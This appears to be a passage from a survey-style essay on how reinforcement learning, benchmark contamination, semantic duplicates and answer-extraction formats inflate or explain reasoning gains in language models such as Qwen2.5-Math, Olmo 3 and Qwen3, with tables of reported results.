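*J* is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a fair coin, where both probabilities are ½ and the model should learn nothing.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different rewards. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500 and improved even when the rewards were spurious.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
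|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer that the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

By the same calculation, random rewards produced 74% of the gain that true rewards did. Rewarding wrong answers produced an even larger gain, although Shao and colleagues note that many of these answers were close to the right ones, so mostly sound reasoning still earned a reward.

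The effect was much weaker in Llama and OLMo models, which improved little with random rewards or got worse. The results also depended on the benchmark. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for true rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than any of the models, true rewards had a clear advantage. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and 4.5 points is between one and two of the test's 30 questions.

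Gupta and Joshi describe a study that fits the formula better, in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for a share of the training questions. With 40% reversed, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with no errors. With 50% reversed, where *J* is 0, the model did not learn. Lv and colleagues used a different model and algorithm from Shao and colleagues, and either difference could explain why pure noise helped in one study and not in the other.

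### Habits from pretraining

Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards strengthen behaviors the model already has. They studied one most closely, which is writing Python code as part of a solution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not run the code, so it predicted the output and wrote that down. Before training, 65% of its answers on MATH-500 included code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

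They also produced the habit directly. When they forced the untrained model to begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15.0 points, about 70% of the gain from random rewards. The same opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. This difference would explain why strengthening existing habits helps one family of models and not another. But code can't account for all of the gain. When Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before. They suggest that other habits, such as avoiding repetition, also contribute.

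Rewards assigned by coin toss don't favour any of the model's habits, so something else in training must. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change the probability of each piece of text. With a limit of 20%, for example, a word with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, while a word at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Upward changes are therefore larger for what the model already tends to write. Without clipping, the random pushes up and down should cancel out on average. When Shao and colleagues switched it off, the reliable gain disappeared, although the runs became erratic and some still improved by chance.

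Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this step. They derived an upper limit on the bias that clipping introduces and concluded that this bias is too small to teach the model anything directly. In their account, clipping makes the model's answers less varied and more confident, which does not reliably improve them. Shao and colleagues kept their explanation in the revised version of February 2026, but they acknowledge that random rewards can produce large gains "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

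### Test questions in Qwen's pretraining data

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose instead, in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, that random rewards help the model recall test questions from its pretraining. To look for this contamination, they gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
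|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (competition problems) | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, version of May 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the exact endings of half of the MATH-500 questions, which it could not have done by guessing, so it must have encountered many of them in pretraining. It also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions after reading only 60% of their text, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. The true overlap could be larger, because the completion test detects only memorised wording and would miss reworded versions of the questions.

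The contamination is well established, but it is harder to show that it explains the gains from random rewards. Random rewards helped most on MATH-500, less on AIME 2024 and little on AIME 2025, which fits that explanation. To test it directly, Wu and colleagues generated long arithmetic expressions with random numbers, which no model could have memorised. Only correct rewards gave steady improvement on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable, and reversed rewards quickly made the model worse. Wu and colleagues infer that memorisation explains the gain on MATH-500. However, the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in requiring long, exact calculation with little choice of method, so a habit that helps with competition problems might not help with them.

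*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also supports this explanation. It traced the effect to particular layers of the network and concluded that random rewards activate shortcuts to memorised answers. But it selected its cases by treating every question that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. That assumes much of what is in dispute, because a question the model had become able to solve would look the same.

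Some evidence suggests that Qwen2.5-Math-7B does more than recall answers. Shao and colleagues report that it stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which it could not have done by repeating memorised answers. When they retold the questions with a different story, it stopped using code. The model may therefore have learned methods that it applies only to questions with familiar wording. Its habit of writing code could even be a form of memorisation, if the pretraining data included benchmark problems with Python solutions.

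The same contamination weakens the evidence from training on ten examples. Yang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B in all their experiments with damaged solutions, and MATH-500 was one of their five benchmarks. Ten examples could bring out memorised solutions as easily as skill. A control with damaged training examples can show that a gain came from the base model, but not whether that model had learned mathematics or memorised the test problems.

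### An untrained model with a better prompt

Part of the gain may come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B does much worse on MATH-500 when the questions are wrapped in its official chat template, the fixed text that marks the user's turn and the model's. As a base model, it had seen little of that template. Much of its apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it had without the template. The instruct version, which had been trained with the template, gained very little.

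Shao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They report on their web page, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that one prompt unrelated to the task raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. If this means percentage points, as such figures do in their paper, the irrelevant prompt raised the score nearly as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting scores in several papers on reinforcement learning. They argue that researchers who claim better reasoning should at least show that the trained model beats the original model when the original has a few solved examples in its prompt.

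### Gains outside the Qwen models

Chen and colleagues report that random rewards also help models without contamination or bad prompts, with gains in the Llama and QwQ families at sizes from 7 to 32 billion parameters. They conclude that contamination alone can't explain the effect, and if this finding holds, neither can bad prompts alone. To explain when such training helps, they offer a mathematical model of the mismatch between random and true rewards. In Gupta and Joshi's summary of this account, a model that is good enough at mathematics can benefit from random rewards whether or not it has memorised the test.

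Shao and colleagues point out that when a strong model gets most answers right, random rewards go mostly to correct answers, but so do random penalties, and GRPO balances the two. The model's high accuracy therefore does not by itself explain why random rewards would help. Chen and colleagues' evidence is also limited. Only their Llama results come from an independent model family, because the Qwen team also developed QwQ, and most of their tests used MATH-500. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues (2025) doubt there is a consistent effect to explain. In Oertell and colleagues' experiments, random rewards did not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse, and they attribute the published gains to details of the algorithms and the evaluation.

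In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi call the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Under all the proposed explanations, random rewards add no mathematical knowledge, so any real ability behind the gain must come from pretraining. Researchers still dispute how much of the gain is ability and how much is memory of the test.

The AIME 2025 results suggest that true rewards can still add something that random ones don't. Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment by Zhu and colleagues that rewarded answers matching the model's own earlier mistakes. When all the labels were wrong in this way, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 9.8 points lower than with correct labels. But the evidence on all these questions comes from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and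 few used models above 32 billion parameters.

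## Gains on unseen items of one benchmark that stop at the next

Wu and colleagues could detect the MATH-500 questions in Qwen's pretraining data because the model completed them word for word. Such leaks are much harder to find when a language model has rewritten the training data. If a source row contains a test question, the rewrite changes the wording but may leave the problem the same, so the small model trains on a test item that a search for matching text will probably miss.

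### Exact and semantic duplicates

An exact duplicate is a training example whose text matches a test item, apart from trivial differences. A semantic duplicate differs in wording but is equivalent in content. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* with a task from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. The task is to flatten a nested list, so that [1, [2, 3]] becomes [1, 2, 3]. Both functions below are simplified. The first is the benchmark's own solution, and the second is one they found in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data.

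```
def flatten_test_item(items):
    waiting, flat = [items], []
    while waiting:
        x = waiting.pop()
        if isinstance(x, list):
            waiting.extend(x)
        else:
            flat.append(x)
    flat.reverse()
    return flat

def flatten_training_example(items):
    flat = []
    for x in items:
        if isinstance(x, list):
            flat.extend(flatten_training_example(x))
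        else:
            flat.append(x)
    return flat
```

The first function keeps a stack of parts it still has to unpack, and the second calls itself on every inner list. A model that has learned either method can solve the test item.

Researchers disagree about what counts as contamination. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a GSM8K training problem that matches a test problem except for the names and numbers, and leaves open whether this is contamination. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025) counts synthetic data that only imitate a benchmark's pattern of reasoning. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts any training data drawn from roughly the same distribution as the test, such as the other half of the same benchmark.

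### Why overlap filters miss rewritten items

Developers usually look for contamination with n-gram filters, which flag a training document if it shares a run of *n* consecutive words with a test item. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the procedures that developers disclosed for nine models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1. Every method the developers named compares strings of text, and the run lengths they gave were between 10 and 20 words. Only the report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a check based on meaning, and it gives no details.

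A little rewording is enough to get a question past such a filter. The MATH test set includes the question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?", and the training set has "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" They share no more than two consecutive words. Yang and colleagues found 79 such pairs within MATH.

They also found that training Llama 2 7B on reworded GSM8K test questions raised its score on the originals from 14.6 to 86.7. In their tests on MMLU and HumanEval, a filter for ten-word runs caught none of the reworded items, partly because their method rewords an item again whenever a detector flags it. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 coding instructions and answers that an OpenAI model wrote, is better evidence of accidental contamination. It contained rewordings of 21 of HumanEval's 164 items, so even fully synthetic data can include reworded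 test items.

Overlap filters are especially unsuitable for checking rewritten data, because rewriting breaks up the runs of words they match. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) used ten-word runs to compare web text with versions that language models had rewritten. The filter flagged 841 documents per billion tokens in the original text and 735 in the rewritten text. The paper presents this as a reduction in contamination, but the count could fall even if every leaked item survived.

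### Duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched by meaning instead. They converted 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its fine-tuning data into numerical representations of meaning. For each test item, they took close matches, including the 100 closest, and had a Gemini model judge whether each was a duplicate. A second Gemini model then checked the ones the first had labeled duplicates.

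The search found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP item and for 76% of the items from CodeForces, a set of harder problems from programming competitions. These duplicates had survived the Olmo team's own filtering, which starts by looking for shared runs of 13 words. The search covered only a small part of the pretraining data, so it probably missed duplicates of other CodeForces items.

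However, these figures depend on a broad definition. In their final check, the researchers looked at whether the training problem gives significant insight into a major part of the test problem, a looser standard than equivalence. When they sorted the pairs by type, 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs had different problem statements and shared only an algorithm.

In one of their MBPP pairs, the test item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a string, and the training example asks for the stretch of a list with the largest sum. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the first problem becomes a case of the second. A person who noticed this would deserve some credit for reasoning, so finding the second problem in the training data doesn't show that the model only had to remember an answer. Olmo 3 also solved only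 46.4% of the MBPP items in the researchers' tests, even though its training data contained a duplicate of every one.

### Training on one half of a benchmark

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half, the "seen" items, and tested it on both halves. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, wrote the worked solutions for training. In the runs with semantic duplicates, the fine-tuning data did not include the test items themselves, even for the seen half.

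From the first benchmark, MuSR, the researchers used only one of the three kinds of problem, the murder mysteries. These are 250 stories of about 1,000 words, each with two suspects. ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles solved by working out from clues who lives in which house, what they drink and so on. The third benchmark is MBPP. The researchers also tested each model on a control benchmark: TrueDetective, a set of detective stories, for MuSR; ARC Challenge, the school science questions, for ZebraLogic; and HumanEval for MBPP. For comparison, they trained other copies on the items in Olmo 3's data that were closest in meaning to the benchmark without being duplicates. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

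| Benchmark | Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates, three kinds | 85.7 to 87.5 | 86.0 to 87.9 | 28.3 to 29.8 |
| MuSR | Similar items | | 65.3 to 68.6 | 25.1 to 26.7 |
| ZebraLogic | None | | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
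| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates, three milder kinds | 36.0 to 39.2 | 36.0 to 36.8 | 49.3 to 50.7 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates, most heavily changed | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| ZebraLogic | Similar items | | 22.9 | |
| MBPP | None | | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | Similar items | | 48.8 | 53.1 |

If a model only memorises solutions, its score should rise on the seen half of a benchmark and stay the same on the unseen half. Training on exact duplicates of MBPP items came close to this pattern, raising scores by 16.6 points on seen items and 2.4 on unseen ones. On MuSR, by contrast, scores on both halves rose by about 20 points, while the score on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, barely changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that the gain extends to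 new items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

ZebraLogic offers much less support for the idea. Training on its semantic duplicates produced no gain on unseen items, so there was no gain to carry over to another test. The most heavily changed duplicates, with reworded text, reordered clues and new categories (such as shapes in place of colours), lowered accuracy by more than eight points on both halves. The researchers tentatively suggest that these puzzles and their solutions differed too much from the originals. Only exact duplicates improved accuracy on unseen items, by 6.5 points, and even that figure is uncertain because Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic. ARC Challenge is also a weak control here, because getting better at logic puzzles need not help with school science.

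### The template behind the MuSR mysteries

The 20-point gain on MuSR is harder to interpret than it looks, because a program generates the logic of every mystery (Sprague, Ye and colleagues, 2023). The program picks one of two suspects as the murderer and assigns that suspect a means, a motive and an opportunity. It gives the innocent suspect two of the three, plus a suspicious fact irrelevant to the crime. GPT-4 then invents evidence for each fact and writes the story around it, without stating who had a motive.

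A solver who knows this can go through a checklist. *ABACUS* (2026), which presents a method for breaking questions into smaller judgements, applies one to a mystery in which someone poisons a man named Murray with bleach. The method has a model rate each suspect's means, opportunity and motive between 0 and 1, then adds up the ratings. Both suspects, Gloria and Chris, could get bleach, but only Gloria has a clear motive, because Murray had leaked her choreography to a rival troupe. Her total is 2.37 and Chris's is 1.55, so the method correctly picks Gloria. The checklist still requires some reasoning, since the model has to recognise a motive in the story. Another model that answered directly chose Chris, after inferring a blackmail motive that the text does not support.

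Knowing the template can raise a model's score about as much as fine-tuning raised Olmo 3's. Sprague and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the mysteries with different prompts. It scored 65.6% when they asked it to reason step by step, 80.4% when they also described the strategy, and 86.0% when they added a solved example. Nobody trained it between these tests, so its general reasoning ability didn't change. Olmo 3 went from 66.0% to between 86% and 88%, and fine-tuning may mostly have taught it the same strategy. But the comparison isn't conclusive. The better prompts raised GPT-3.5's score only from 56.0% to 70.0%, so a weak model may need better judgement as well as the strategy.

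The quality of the worked solutions accounts for a smaller part of the gain. Olmo 3 reached about 86% when Opus 4.5 wrote them and about 82% when GPT-4.1 mini did. Either teacher's solutions would have shown the model how the mysteries work, so the difference suggests that it also learned something from the better reasoning.

Contamination in the ordinary sense can't explain the gain on unseen items. The model did not train on any version of the unseen half, and Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of MuSR elsewhere in Olmo 3's data. Sprague and colleagues' program generated each mystery separately, so training on a duplicate of one mystery helps with the others only as much as training on any mystery of the same kind. The score on unseen mysteries could have risen because the model was more familiar with the question type, as in the comparison of newer and older models, or because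 it had become better at drawing conclusions from a story.

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude from the similar items that sharing a topic is not enough to produce the gain, which seems right. But the closest matches to MuSR scored only about 0.4 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and none were mysteries of this type. Training on them shows the effect of loosely related text, so it also leaves open whether the model needed this particular template or would have learned as much from other detective stories.

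#### Could the control have shown transfer?

The TrueDetective scores are weak evidence that the model learned only the template, because Olmo 3 could not do the test to begin with. *True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2022) collects 191 puzzles from a website where people write and solve short mysteries. Most have four suspects, and guessing gives about 24%. Human solvers average 47%, and GPT-4 reached 38% in 2023. Olmo 3 scored 28.3%, with a standard error of 3.3 points, which is hardly distinguishable from guessing.

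A model could get better at weighing evidence and still fail nearly all of these puzzles. A real improvement of five points could also have gone unnoticed, since the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 4.7 points if the scores are independent. Even much stronger models can fail these puzzles. *AbductionBench* (2026) describes one about a murder in a department store, in which GPT-5.6 Luna reasoned helpfully about the clues but named the wrong suspect. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that a flat score on an imperfect control is only weak evidence against transfer. The MuSR experiment shows clearly that the gain reached unseen items, but gives little information about whether it extended further.

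### Transfer from MBPP to HumanEval

The control in the MBPP experiment was HumanEval, which the model could already partly solve, and the gain did carry over to it. Training on semantic duplicates of half of MBPP raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, a gain of about 19 of its 164 items. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of this difference would be 5.4 points, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. The gain on MBPP's unseen half was smaller, at 7.2 points, and is less certain statistically.

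This is real transfer to a second benchmark with its own items. An MBPP item describes the task in a sentence, whereas HumanEval gives the start of a function for the model to complete. But the two benchmarks are similar, since both ask for short Python functions. The result doesn't show whether the model also became better at larger programs or at reasoning outside programming.

Training on exact duplicates had no such effect, and the HumanEval score fell to 49.2%. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), an earlier draft of the same study, suggests that the semantic duplicates were varied enough to require some generalization. Claude Opus 4.5 had written five different wordings of each problem and several solutions with different structures, so memorising one text was less likely to be enough. Its instructions also required a comment above every line of code explaining the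 step. The trained model may have learned to plan its code in words as it wrote, which could help on both benchmarks. The experiment varied the wording, algorithms and comments together, so the results don't show which of them mattered.

### A realistic number of duplicates

In the split-half experiments, the fine-tuning examples were all duplicates, which is far from normal practice. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with a duplicate rate based on their search. Of the 0.1% of training examples closest to an MBPP item, about 40% were duplicates of it, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples (0.4 × 0.001).

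The researchers applied this rate to MuSR. They took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples, replaced 500 with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 seen mysteries, and trained each model on the resulting set. They trained other copies on the ordinary examples alone or with 500 exact duplicates. The table shows accuracy on the 125 unseen mysteries after ten passes through the data.

| Base model | Before training | No duplicates | Exact duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Gain of semantic duplicates over none |
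|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 62.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 65.6 | 68.9 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 75.0 | 74.7 | 11.4 |

The gain is statistically significant in all three models. It is less certain for Olmo 3, where semantic duplicates made no difference after five passes. Olmo 3's accuracy without duplicates fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten. Measured against the 57.4%, the gain from semantic duplicates is only 5 points. In the two Qwen models, the advantage was already clear after five passes.

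The rate is realistic for a benchmark like MBPP, whose tasks are so basic that many people will have written the same program independently, but not for MuSR, which had no duplicates in Olmo 3's data. Because the researchers duplicated all the seen items at once, two-suspect murder mysteries made up 5% of the training set, and each model trained on them ten times. The experiment therefore shows the effect that a modest share of benchmark-like data can have, but not how much contamination has raised existing MuSR scores.

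Qwen3-8B also improved modestly on TrueDetective, the control, after training with semantic duplicates, which counts against the view that the gain stops at MuSR. Olmo 3 stayed close to guessing on TrueDetective. Some of what a model learns from these mysteries may transfer, if the model is good enough at the control for an improvement to show.

### Held-out items as evidence about reformatted data

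A held-out split of the target benchmark can rule out memorised answers, but by itself it can't show that a model reasons better. A developer who reformats data for a benchmark might address concerns about contamination by removing every duplicate and testing only on held-out items. On MuSR, a model trained and tested this way gained about 20 points, but nobody can tell from that score how much of the gain came from learning the template and how much from better reasoning.

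The problem gets worse as the rewriting gets better. If reformatted examples look just like items from the target benchmark, they meet the widest definition of contamination, the one in *When Benchmarks Leak*. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiments with DataTune, all 3,000 rewritten examples for a task imitated the target items, compared with 5% of the training set in the realistic run on MuSR. The gain on temporal sequences, one of their two best-supported results, is especially likely to raise doubts about format familiarity, because the items are so repetitive that a model could learn how they work from a few examples. Learning a template should matter less on benchmarks whose items have little in common.

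Whether this matters depends on what the developer wants. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss an objection to their project, that developers may no longer need models to generalize far beyond their training data because they could add all common tasks to that data. On this view, the usefulness of current models suggests that the approach works. Spiesberger and colleagues accept the point but reply that developers should then say openly that test items resemble the training data. They add that even perfect performance on familiar kinds of task may not be equivalent to handling unfamiliar ones.

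The objection is strongest for benchmarks like MBPP, because people need short Python functions, and a model that has practised all the common ones is useful however it learned them. It is much weaker for MuSR, because hardly anyone needs a model to solve two-suspect mysteries built from a checklist, and a high score matters mainly as evidence that the model can reason about other texts.

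## Synthetic training that carries over to other reasoning tasks

Gains like the one on MuSR would be easier to interpret if the training data looked nothing like the test. In two studies from 2026, researchers trained small models on program-generated problems about invented people and properties, and the models got better at questions about the real world and at competition mathematics. These results are among the best evidence that synthetic data can teach a skill that transfers. But in both studies a program scored the models by searching their text for an answer, and a model can gain points just by writing its answer where the program will find it.

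### Questions about invented worlds

To answer a multi-hop question, a model has to combine facts from several documents. To say where a film's director was born, for example, it needs the director's name from one article and the birthplace from another. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, tried to teach this skill with questions about made-up people.

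The training questions came from four generators, 10,000 from each. PhantomWiki invents 25 people at a time, writes an article about each, and produces questions such as "Who is the nephew of a friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" GSM-∞ produces arithmetic word problems. The third generator produces questions about how two members of a family are related, and the fourth produces puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. All four fill in fixed templates and compute the answers themselves. The questions contain no facts about the real world, so the models couldn't have learned any from them that would help on the tests.

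The main experiments used models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. The tests were 500 questions from each of five multi-hop benchmarks. Each question came with the articles needed to answer it, mixed with irrelevant ones. In one benchmark, CofCA, the articles contain altered facts, so a model can't answer from memory. The score is F1, which gives partial credit:

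F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* is the share of the model's answer that is correct, and *R* is the share of the correct answer that the model gave. If the correct answer is two names and the model gives both plus a wrong one, *P* is 2/3, *R* is 1 and F1 is 0.8.

Kabra and colleagues report gains on all five benchmarks, whichever generator produced the questions. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, gained the most, with F1 rising by 56% to 131% after training on PhantomWiki. These are relative gains from a low start (0.14 on the benchmark MuSiQue, for example), so the trained model was still weak. Two larger models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, improved less consistently. Limited memory forced the researchers to train these two with smaller batches, so the training settings, rather than model size, may explain the weaker results.

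The next table shows several of their experiments on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require information from two Wikipedia articles. Each score has a standard error of about 0.02.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for putting an answer in the required tags | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions to GSM-∞ problems | 0.40 | 0.58 |
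| Reinforcement learning, reward for correct answers to GSM-∞ problems | 0.48 | 0.67 |

The second row controls for answer format by rewarding the models for putting their final answer between two tags, whether or not the answer was right. Kabra and colleagues conclude that this training does not help the Qwen3 models, and that everything these models gained from the synthetic questions must therefore be skill at combining facts. For Qwen3-0.6B, the control does leave most of the gain unexplained. But for Qwen3-1.7B, rewarding the tags alone produced more than half as much gain as the arithmetic problems did, and the remaining difference is within sampling error. A third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, went from 0.02 to 0.43 when rewarded for the tags alone, so a large part of its improvement came from answer format, as the researchers acknowledge.

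The pace of the gains during training fits this division. The models trained on each question only once, so the score at each step shows the effect of the questions seen so far. Qwen3-0.6B improved steadily on all five benchmarks throughout the 10,000 questions, whereas Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct soon levelled off. Models learn an answer format quickly, as in *WildSci*, so format learning is unlikely to explain a rise that continues through thousands of questions.

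Kabra and colleagues also looked at the reasoning the models wrote before answering. MuSiQue and CofCA come with the correct answer to each intermediate step, such as the director's name in the film example. As training went on, the models' reasoning contained these intermediate answers more often, although the reward never depended on them. This is good evidence that training changed more than the final answers. It doesn't prove that the reasoning improved, because the measure counts any mention of an intermediate answer, so a model could also score higher by listing more names from the articles.

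The trained models also improved on new fictional worlds, including on questions that needed more steps than any in training. Recalling Wikipedia can't explain that improvement. The gain on CofCA's altered articles, where memorised facts would lead to wrong answers, suggests that better recall doesn't fully explain the gains on the real benchmarks either.

### Logic problems of increasing richness

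Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, used training problems even less like the tests. Their program, ScaleLogic, writes a list of facts and rules followed by four statements, exactly one of which follows from the list. They varied the kinds of rule allowed and the depth of the problems, which is the number of inference steps needed to get from the facts to the correct statement. Here are two invented examples, one from each end of the range.

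| | Simplest kind | Richest kind |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Nina is a nurse. | Nina works nights. Nina does not own a car. Nina does not take the bus. |
| Rules | If Nina is a nurse, Nina works nights. If Nina works nights, Nina sleeps late. | Anyone who works nights and does not own a car takes the tram or the bus. If Nina takes the tram, Nina has a season ticket. |
| What follows | Nina sleeps late. | Nina has a season ticket. |

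In the simplest kind, each rule leads directly to the next. In the richest kind, a solver has to apply a general rule to Nina, check both of its conditions, keep two possibilities open and then rule one out. If we delete "Nina does not take the bus", the conclusion no longer follows, although the text looks almost the same. ScaleLogic creates its wrong options in a similar way. It builds a complete proof for each of the four statements, then breaks three of them by removing a fact or rule or, where the logic allows "not", negating part of one. It also replaces properties like "nurse" with random five-letter strings, so common sense doesn't help.

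The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on these problems with reinforcement learning until it solved 90% of new ones. They then tested it on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two with multiple-choice questions, mostly in science. Its average score before training was 49.39. The table compares models trained on problems up to 12 steps deep, except in the first row, where the depth is 16 because shallower problems were too easy. The last number of training steps in the table is an interpolation between their results for depths of 8 and 14.

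| Rules allowed | Training steps needed | Gain on the eight benchmarks, in points |
|---|---|---|
| "If … then" only | 12 | 0.49 |
| Also "and" | 24 | 2.04 |
| Also "not" | 34 | 2.31 |
| Also "or" | 102 | 4.90 |
| Also "anyone" | about 280 | 8.10 |

The gain rises with every addition, but so does the amount of training, so this comparison can't show that the richer logic helped. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared models after about 100 steps each. The simplest logic, now at a depth of 96, gave a gain of 2.32 points after 80 steps, and the richest, at a depth of 8, gave 6.33 after 98. Most of these results come from single training runs, and the averages for the simplest logic fluctuate by a point or more between neighbouring depths. The small differences in the upper rows may therefore be chance, but the four-point difference between the simplest and richest logic is probably real.

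Familiarity with the format alone does not easily explain this pattern. The prompt layout, number of options, answer form and reward were the same at every level. If the models had gained only by learning the layout or getting used to choosing among four statements, the simplest problems should have helped about as much as the richest ones. Most of the test questions also have no options to choose from.

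Further controls used the richest logic at a depth of 8, with the same problems and about the same amount of training.

| Training | New ScaleLogic problems | Average on the eight benchmarks | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.35 | 49.39 | |
| Reward for correct answers | 90.30 | 55.72 | +6.33 |
| Reward for the required answer format | 37.43 | 49.36 | −0.03 |
| Random reward | 32.17 | 48.06 | −1.33 |
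| Fine-tuning on correct proofs | 97.30 | 24.08 | −25.31 |

Random rewards slightly lowered the average in this study, although they had greatly helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B in Shao and colleagues' experiment. The improvement here depended on rewarding correct answers, so it is much harder to attribute to the side effects of reinforcement learning.

The trained model also improved on other kinds of logic puzzles. Its score on ZebraLogic, which has puzzles about who lives in which house, rose from 64.70 to 75.10. Spiesberger and colleagues had trained Olmo 3 on reworded ZebraLogic items and found no gain on the unseen half. The two studies used different models, training methods and forms of the test, so we can't say which difference mattered. But training data that closely resembled the benchmark was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for improving scores on it.

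After 414 training steps on problems up to 14 steps deep, the average on the eight benchmarks reached 60.05, a gain of 10.66 points. A model with 8 billion parameters gained 9.60 points from training at the same depth. The smaller model's gains ranged from 3.5 points on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, to 22.1 on AIME 2024. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions but counts as much in the average as benchmarks with hundreds.

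### When a right answer counts as wrong

A language model answers in running text, so a scoring program uses an answer extractor to find the answer before comparing it with the correct one. If training changes where a model writes its answers, the score can change even if the answers don't.

Lyu gives the example of a question about a runner's average speed from ARC Challenge, a school science benchmark. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ends its response with the correct option, "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the same model puts the letter B in a box. An extractor that accepts only boxed answers marks the trained model correct and the base model wrong. Measured with this extractor over 500 questions, accuracy is 30.6 points higher after training.

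To find out how much of such a gain comes from the placement of answers, Lyu scored the same stored responses a second time with another extractor, which accepts a clearly stated answer either in a box or in the text. It treats both models alike and counts a response as wrong if it can't find an answer. The share of the gain due to format is then

format share = (reported gain − gain with the second extractor) / reported gain

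In the example, the gain is 9.8 points with the second extractor, so the format share is (30.6 − 9.8) / 30.6 = 68%. Even 9.8 is probably too high, because the second extractor missed 43 of the base model's correct answers, most of them on their own line. Language models that read a sample of 80 responses from each model judged the two equally accurate.

Lyu applied the method to four pairs of base and trained models of about 7 billion parameters, on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC Challenge. The models had been trained on mathematics, so these benchmarks were outside their training domain. In 46 comparisons, a published extractor reported a clear gain and the second extractor could get answers from enough of both models' responses. The average gain in these comparisons fell from 22.5 points to 4.0 with the second extractor, for a format share of 82% of the total gain.

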